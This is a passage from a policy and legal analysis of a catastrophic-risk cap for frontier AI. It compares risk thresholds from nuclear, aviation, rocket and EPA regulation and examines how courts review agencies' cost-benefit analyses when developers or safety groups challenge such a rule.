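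A limit on expected casualties gives large accidents no extra weight, so the FAA adds a separate safeguard against them. Operators generally need a way to end a flight that goes off course, often by destroying the rocket, unless they can show that any plausible failure would harm few people.

### Cancer risk from air pollutants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required limits on hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". In July 1987, a week before the backfit decision, the same appeals court ruled that the EPA had considered cost too early in regulating vinyl chloride. The agency must first decide what level of risk is acceptable without considering cost. It may then consider cost and feasibility when deciding how much stricter the limit should be to provide the ample margin.

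The EPA applied the ruling to benzene in 1989. It had asked the public about four approaches: judging each case separately, allowing no more than one cancer case a year, or limiting the most exposed person's lifetime risk to either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Under the final method, which combined parts of these, the EPA presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person is acceptable, but it also considers how many people face each level of risk and how uncertain the estimates are. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost into account.

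Suppose a chemical plant gives its nearest neighbour a lifetime cancer risk of 3 in 10,000. The EPA would normally require the plant to reduce that to about 1 in 10,000, even if doing so was very expensive. It could then decide not to require equipment that would cut the risk further, to 1 in 100,000, because the equipment cost too much for the few cancers it would prevent. The EPA calculates the risk itself, using models of how pollution spreads and how each chemical causes cancer, and converts the result into requirements for equipment and emissions. The plant has to meet those requirements but does not have to prove that its risk is below a particular probability.

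Congress built the method into the 1990 amendments to the Act. The EPA now sets technology standards first, based on what the cleanest plants achieve, and reviews the remaining risk within eight years. The president may exempt a plant from the requirements of both steps for up to two years at a time if the technology is unavailable and national security favours an exemption. In 2025 President Trump used this power for coal plants, chemical manufacturers and others facing standards issued the year before. Critics disputed that the technology was unavailable. If an AI statute had a similar clause, a president could exempt the largest developers from a strict cap.

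### A fixed floor compared with net benefits

For both the EPA and the NRC, the statute requires a minimum level of safety whatever the cost, and officials weigh costs only when deciding whether to require more. Without such a statute, an agency should normally choose the option with the greatest net benefits, which may be a weak cap or no cap. The table compares the two approaches using the example rule and an invented floor of 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as Option A.

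| Invented case | Highest net benefits | Floor, then a cost test |
|---|---|---|
| Example so far | Option A | Option A |
| Option A also delays $10 billion a year of AI benefits | No cap | Option A |
| Event kills 10 million Americans, not 1 million | Option B | Option B |

The floor changes the result only when the cost-benefit analysis would permit more risk than the floor does. In the second row, it costs the country $6 billion a year on the monetised figures. Supporters would accept that loss in return for a guarantee that does not depend on the latest estimate of AI's benefits or on a baseline probability that officials can adjust. Opponents would reply, as they would to any safety-first limit, that the money might save more lives elsewhere.

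The floor has a practical advantage for an AI rule because an agency can say what level of risk is unacceptable even if it cannot defend its estimate of the baseline. The agency would still have to show whether each developer meets the floor, and Congress would have to choose this design. The FRONTIER Act's test has no such minimum.

### Borrowing the numbers for AI

Behrens and Özcan argue that AI should have strict risk thresholds modelled on those of older industries. They find that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments decide what risk is acceptable and companies must demonstrate safety, whereas AI developers largely set their own rules. They note that countries often act only after a disaster, as the United States did when it passed a dam-safety law in 1978 following several failures. They concede that no other industry resembles advanced AI in all its key features.

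Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, systematically searched federal agencies for precedents for AI regulation. They scored agencies on measures such as the number of restrictions, the share of staff with doctorates and how often their rules mention risk assessment. The EPA ranked first, with the NRC and the FAA's space office near the top. The search helps identify agencies to study, but it does not show that their methods work for AI, and the researchers explicitly do not endorse them. They also tried to measure attention to unlikely but very harmful events, but dropped that measure because they could not get valid results.

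If an existing risk limit were applied to AI, the chance of catastrophe it allowed would depend heavily on what it originally limited. The table converts each existing standard into a chance of an AI catastrophe, assuming all 340 million Americans face the same risk.

| Standard applied to AI | If the event kills 1 million Americans | If it kills every American |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acceptable lifetime risk, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,100 a year | 1 in 700,000 a year |
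| NRC accident goal, 5 in 10 million a year | 1 in 5,900 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| Aircraft failure, 1 in a billion per hour, for one system running all year | 1 in 114,000 a year | 1 in 114,000 a year |
| EPA target lifetime risk, 1 in a million | 1 in 210,000 a year | 1 in 70 million a year |
| Rocket limit, applied to each model release | 1 in 10 billion per release | 1 in 3.4 trillion per release |

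For an event that kills a million people, the resulting caps range from one looser than Option A to one so strict that no developer could show it had met it. The EPA and NRC figures are loose because they limit each person's risk separately, and an event that kills 1 American in 340 adds little to any one person's risk. The rocket limit is extremely strict because it counts every expected casualty. The aircraft figure does not depend on the number of deaths. Advocates who want AI to be as safe as nuclear power or aviation therefore still have to choose between very different limits.

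Either of the two loosest figures would rule out the 1 in 1,000 baseline and allow Option A. If Congress adopted one of them as a minimum standard, the agency would have to cut the risk to that level and could then use net benefits to decide whether to reduce it further, to 1 in 10,000.

### What AI lacks

Nuclear and aviation regulators can check their estimates against experience. By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three units at Fukushima as core-damage accidents gives a rate of about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. That is worse than the NRC's benchmark, although the Chernobyl reactor was of a type no American utility operates. There is no comparable record for AI. Reactors also keep much the same design for decades, whereas AI systems change so quickly that evidence about one model may be of little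 use in judging its successor.

The lack of a model of how accidents happen is harder to make up for. Multiplying failure rates works when parts fail independently. Three independent AI safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 10 would together let through 1 in 1,000, but if the same attacks defeat all three, 1 in 10 gets through. Attackers look for ways to defeat every safeguard at once, while equipment failures are not deliberate. The NRC recognised this difference in 1986, when it left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A terrorist using an AI model to design a weapon is much closer to sabotage than to equipment failure.

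Even industries with good data have produced misleading risk estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 flights, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers had every reason to want a low figure, and so would an AI company that needed an estimate below 1 in 10,000 to release a product. The regulator would therefore need its own analysts, or at least auditors whom the company did not choose.

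The worst case in the older industries also has physical limits. A reactor can release only the radioactive material it contains, and a rocket's debris can travel only so far. Regulators can therefore sometimes limit the consequences and worry less about the probability. The NRC's proposed microreactor rule would require applicants to show that even a severe accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, and would limit fuel to 10 metric tons (National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026)). The nearest equivalent for AI might be to keep a model's weights under tight control and maintain a reliable way to shut it down, much as launch operators can destroy a stray rocket. Neither measure would help once someone had copied the weights or learned from the model how to make a pathogen.

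These gaps count most against a cap that each developer must prove it meets. In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds for AI, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued that limits on risk are more principled than limits on what a model can do, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to use risk figures to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and to base release decisions mainly on the capabilities. The EPA similarly turns a cancer risk into an emissions limit, although it has far better evidence for the conversion.

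In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee recommended judging the regulations as a whole by whether plants that followed them met the safety goals, and not using the goals to make decisions about individual plants, such as whether to license them. It admitted that nobody could calculate the risks precisely, but argued that regulators would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them. An AI agency could likewise announce a risk goal of 1 in 10,000 a year and write specific rules on testing, security and shutdown, revising them if the evidence suggested that the industry was missing the goal.

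Such a goal would be easier to adopt than Option A but also easier to ignore. The NRC's policy has not changed since 1986, partly because in 2001 the commissioners rejected a staff revision that would have added the core-damage figure. Each significant rule written to meet the goal would still need its own cost-benefit case. The NRC adopted its safety goals eleven years after the first full study of reactor risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its rules.

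## When a court can set aside a rule over its cost-benefit analysis

A court could still set aside an AI limit that passed OIRA's review. A developer could sue over a limit it considered too strict, or a safety group over one it considered too lax, and either would search the agency's cost-benefit analysis for mistakes.

### How the analysis reaches a judge

Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to enforce it, and Circular A-4 is only guidance. A developer therefore cannot sue merely because the agency used the wrong discount rate or passed over the option with the highest net benefits. Its claim has to rest on the statute behind the rule or on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said a rule normally fails that test if the agency relied on factors Congress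 did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached an implausible conclusion. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule, so its lawyers cannot supply new ones later.

If an agency gives its cost-benefit analysis as a reason for a rule, a court can set the rule aside over a serious mistake in the analysis. *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision that replaced the court's 2007 ruling, concerned fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had tightened the standards until the cost of a further improvement equalled its benefit. But it gave cuts in carbon emissions no value, because published estimates of that value varied so widely.

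The court found it arbitrary for NHTSA to put no dollar value on cutting carbon emissions. The government's lawyer had conceded that the range of estimates started at $3 per ton of carbon, and a National Academy of Sciences committee had used $50. NHTSA had also put dollar values on other uncertain effects, such as crashes and congestion. One group calculated that a $50 value could raise the 2011 target by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, compared with an increase of only 1.5 from the whole rule. The judges wrote that the value was "certainly not zero" and ordered NHTSA to include a figure. In a footnote, they cited the 2003 circular, which tells agencies to monetise effects where possible. A court can therefore use the circular against an agency even though nobody can sue to enforce it.

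An agency can avoid this danger by not relying on the analysis. According to Mondaq, the EPA said in its 2024 proposal for gas turbines that its review of costs was not meant to be a cost-benefit analysis.

But an agency cannot defend a rule with a cost-benefit analysis that was not among its reasons for adopting it. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's decision that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The EPA's impact analysis put the costs at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from cuts in fine particles that the controls would also produce. The Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four because the agency had decided to regulate without considering cost, and it did not count the analysis in the EPA's favour because the agency had not relied on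 it.

### How the statute's wording sets the role of cost

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires these standards to be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". Congress had explicitly told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, so the Court would not infer permission from vague words in this one.

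Industry argued that a very strict standard could damage health by closing factories and impoverishing workers. The Court agreed, but found that Congress had dealt with this elsewhere, for instance by allowing some plants extra time when their operation was essential to public health. Under an AI statute with similar wording, a court would probably give the same answer to a developer who argued that the cap would lead to deaths by slowing medical research.

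The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires standards that protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". The Supreme Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan*, a 1981 case about cotton dust. Congress had already put workers' health ahead of every consideration except what industry could achieve, so the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits. The law behind the fuel-economy rule also uses the word "feasible", but it lists four factors to consider in setting the "maximum feasible" standard, including economic practicability. The Ninth Circuit held that NHTSA could therefore use cost-benefit analysis, though the statute did not require it.

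*Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) was about fish killed by power plants' cooling-water intakes. The Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". The EPA declined to require the most protective technology at existing plants because it would have cost about nine times as much as the EPA's rule and saved only somewhat more fish. The Supreme Court allowed that comparison, which resembles the choice between Options A and B.

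In *Michigan*, the Court held that the word "appropriate" requires at least some attention to cost, but it did not require a formal analysis or a dollar value for every benefit. The table applies the wording from all four cases to the example.

| Wording in an AI statute | Case on similar wording | Role of cost | Likely result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit "requisite to protect the public", with an adequate margin of safety | Air quality, 2001 | Barred | Option B or stricter, if the agency finds that safety requires it |
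| The lowest risk "to the extent feasible" | Cotton dust, 1981 | Matters only if the industry cannot bear it | Option B, if developers can meet it |
| The "best technology available" for minimising the risk | Cooling water, 2009 | Allowed | Option A or B, with reasons |
| Any limit that is "appropriate and necessary" | Mercury, 2015 | Required | Option A, or B with a good explanation |

Congress could also write the probability into the statute, and then the courts would have no choice of cap to review.

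The *Entergy* ruling relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* still stand, but judges now decide for themselves what a new statute means. Where Congress gives an agency discretion, with a word such as "appropriate", courts check that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion and reasons sensibly. Courts still defer more to an agency's factual findings and policy judgements.

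The change matters for the FRONTIER Act because its test of acceptable mitigation can be read leniently or strictly. In a court dispute, judges would choose between the two readings and give the Commerce Department's view only as much weight as its arguments deserved. If the under secretary used the bill's narrow rulemaking power to impose Option A, developers could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authorisation from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance.

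A statute doesn't have to specify a numerical risk limit. In *Whitman*, the Court rejected the argument that Congress must say how much of a harm is too much. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it also refused to require a numerical ceiling in a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission raise money for a telephone and internet fund. Congress could probably tell an agency to set a limit "requisite to protect the public" and let the agency choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

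### Small and uncertain probabilities

In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless there was clear proof otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. Four justices read the statute to require a finding that the workplace posed a "significant risk", which OSHA had not made. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had given OSHA too much power without guidance.

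Justice Stevens gave two examples of what he meant. A 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water "clearly could not be considered significant", but a reasonable person might well act on a 1 in 1,000 chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapours containing 2 percent benzene would be fatal. The first figure is for a single drink, while the second is for repeated exposure. Someone who drank four glasses a day for 70 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, only ten times smaller than the risk from the vapours.

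The example's baseline of 1 in 1,000 matches Stevens's higher figure only by coincidence. His figure is one person's risk, apparently from years of exposure, while the baseline is the yearly chance of an event that kills 1 American in 340. An average American's risk of dying in that event is 1 in 340,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,250 over 80 years. Option A would cut the 80-year risk to about 1 in 42,500. A developer challenging Option B could argue that the risk remaining after Option A is no longer significant. The agency could reply that a million deaths at once are significant for the country, whatever the risk to each person. No court has decided whether an agency can make that argument under a test designed for workers exposed to a chemical.

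Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that the existing exposure presented a significant risk. A rule could pass a cost-benefit analysis and still fail that test. In the example, Option A came out ahead on average across the experts' three possible baselines, but the experts put 60 percent of their weight on a baseline where the risk was already well below the cap. The agency's best reply is that the risk should be averaged over all three baselines. That average is about a 9 in 10,000 chance of the event each year, and the agency can act on it without knowing which baseline is true.

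Only three justices joined the passage that contains both the burden of proof and the two examples, so it is not binding, although regulators still cite it. The passage would help an AI agency in other ways. Under it, an agency need not calculate the exact probability of harm, and it may make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them.

Three years later, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to assume that a disaster would not happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste buried in salt would never leak, while admitting that water might enter after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human intrusion. The Court upheld the assumption for three reasons. The NRC was using it for a limited purpose, and had balanced it with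 a cautious assumption that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. The NRC was also making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where the justices thought courts should be most deferential.

Phillips-Robins cites the Court's willingness to let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero as one sign that governments neglect catastrophes. The ruling would give less support to an agency that treated AI risk as zero. The baseline risk determines whether an AI cap is worth having at all, so the agency could hardly say it was using the zero for a limited purpose, and it would need an equally important cautious assumption to offset it. Only the Court's deference to scientific predictions would easily apply to AI, and it would protect an agency that chose a risk of 1 in 1,000 just as well.

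Some scholars doubt that this extra deference is justified. Elliott (2021) points out that the benzene decision applied ordinary standards of review to questions at the frontiers of science, and that ordinary review is already undemanding. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference on how far to pursue uncertain effects in environmental reviews. The ruling does not directly cover cost-benefit analysis, but an agency defending its baseline would cite it.

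### How a developer would attack the cap

In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the decision an agency would most fear, the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule requiring companies to include board candidates nominated by some shareholders in their voting materials. Commenters reported that contested board elections had cost large companies between $4 million and $14 million each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replied that directors might choose not to oppose these candidates, but it offered no evidence of this and made no cost estimate of its own. To show that the rule would improve companies' performance, the SEC relied on two studies the court found unpersuasive and dismissed numerous studies that suggested the opposite.

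Critics thought that such close review would discourage agencies from regulating at all, and supporters thought it would make rules more rational. It is uncertain how far this approach applies beyond the SEC, because the SEC's statutes require it to consider efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. If an AI statute contained a similar list, the agency should expect equally close review.

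The cost of delay is probably the easiest part of Option A to challenge. If the agency counted only developers' compliance spending, and developers submitted evidence that slower releases would cost the public another $10 billion a year, the rule would no longer appear worth its cost. The agency would not have to accept the developers' figure, but it would have to give its own or explain why it could not. A court would be less willing to defer to the agency on this cost than on the probability of catastrophe, because delays and lost sales are ordinary business matters.

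The baseline is weaker as evidence but easier to defend in court, if the agency publishes the whole range of estimates and explains its choice. A developer would point to the superforecasters, whose median estimate implies a yearly chance of about 3 in 10,000, half the chance Option A needs to break even. If the agency cited only the surveys with higher estimates, it would repeat the SEC's mistake.

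A recent Supreme Court ruling would help a developer attack the claim that the cap removes 90 percent of the risk. In *Ohio v. EPA* (June 2024), the Court suspended an EPA plan to cut pollution that drifts between states. The EPA had chosen the required controls by analysing what was cost-effective across 23 states, but separate litigation had put the plan on hold in about half of them. The justices found, by five votes to four, that the EPA had probably failed to explain why the same controls still made sense for the rest. An AI agency would likewise have to explain whether the cap was still worthwhile if Congress or a court exempted some developers.

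In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (August 2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, faulted the SEC for not considering the combined economic effect of two related rules on short selling and securities lending. Similarly, if the government already required screening of DNA orders, Option A would have less risk to remove, and an analysis that ignored this overlap would be easy to attack.

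Another weakness of Option B is that it costs $4 billion more than Option A but saves only 90 more expected lives. But few statutes require an agency to maximise net benefits. Under wording such as "appropriate", a court would probably accept B if the agency acknowledged its lower net benefits and gave a reason for choosing it, such as the harm to institutions that the VSL leaves out. The court would be less likely to accept B without that explanation.

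A rule can stay in force even after the agency loses in court. The Fifth Circuit left the SEC's rules in place while the agency reconsidered them, whereas the D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's rule entirely. In the example, the country would lose $4 billion in net benefits for each year without Option A. An AI firm founded a decade after the rule could also sue, unless the statute set an earlier deadline, because the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) that the usual six-year limit on such lawsuits starts when the rule first injures the company suing.

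### How a safety group would attack it

A group that thought Option A too lax would first have to show that the choice injured its members. In 2006, the D.C. Circuit allowed an environmental group to sue over a rule that, by the other side's estimate, gave each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. Choosing A over B raises an average American's risk of dying in the event by more than that, about 1 in 47,000 over 80 years. But the court has since required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who opposed an abortion drug could not sue, partly because the link between the government's decision and their injuries was too speculative. A judge who doubted the 1 in 1,000 baseline could dismiss the safety group's case without reviewing the cost-benefit analysis.

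If the case went ahead, the group would probably attack the treatment of foreign deaths first. Option B has the higher net benefit if the 10 million deaths abroad are valued like American ones, and the 2003 circular's practice of listing those deaths separately would not settle the matter for a judge. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), another federal appeals court let an agency count the worldwide benefits of cutting carbon emissions. In 2020, a federal trial judge in California went further and rejected a repeal of limits on methane leaks, partly because the Interior Department had counted only the climate harm within the United States. The agency would answer that methane's worldwide effect is well studied, whereas its estimate of deaths abroad from AI is one guess based on another.

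The group would have a better case if the agency declined to monetise deaths because the probability was uncertain, then chose a weak cap based on the figures it had monetised. NHTSA made the same mistake with carbon in the fuel-economy case. The agency could distinguish that case because the court had peer-reviewed estimates of the value of carbon, while the estimates for AI come mostly from surveys and forecasting panels. That would be a fair objection to any single figure, but a weaker reason to treat the risk as zero.

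Loosening an existing cap would also need an explanation. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies may change their positions if they acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider how people have relied on the old position. An agency that replaced Option B with Option A could claim a $3.1 billion gain by moving foreign deaths out of its main estimate. It could cite the president's order to use the 2003 version of Circular A-4, but it would be safer to explain why, under the statute, those deaths no longer affected the choice.

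If no agency proposed a cap, the group could petition for one and sue over a refusal. Courts seldom overturn such refusals, but in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases merely by pointing to uncertainty about climate change. The EPA had to say whether the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgement. An agency with a statutory duty to address dangerous AI might have to address the same question about the 1 in 1,000 chance, and it could lawfully answer that the chance is too uncertain to judge.
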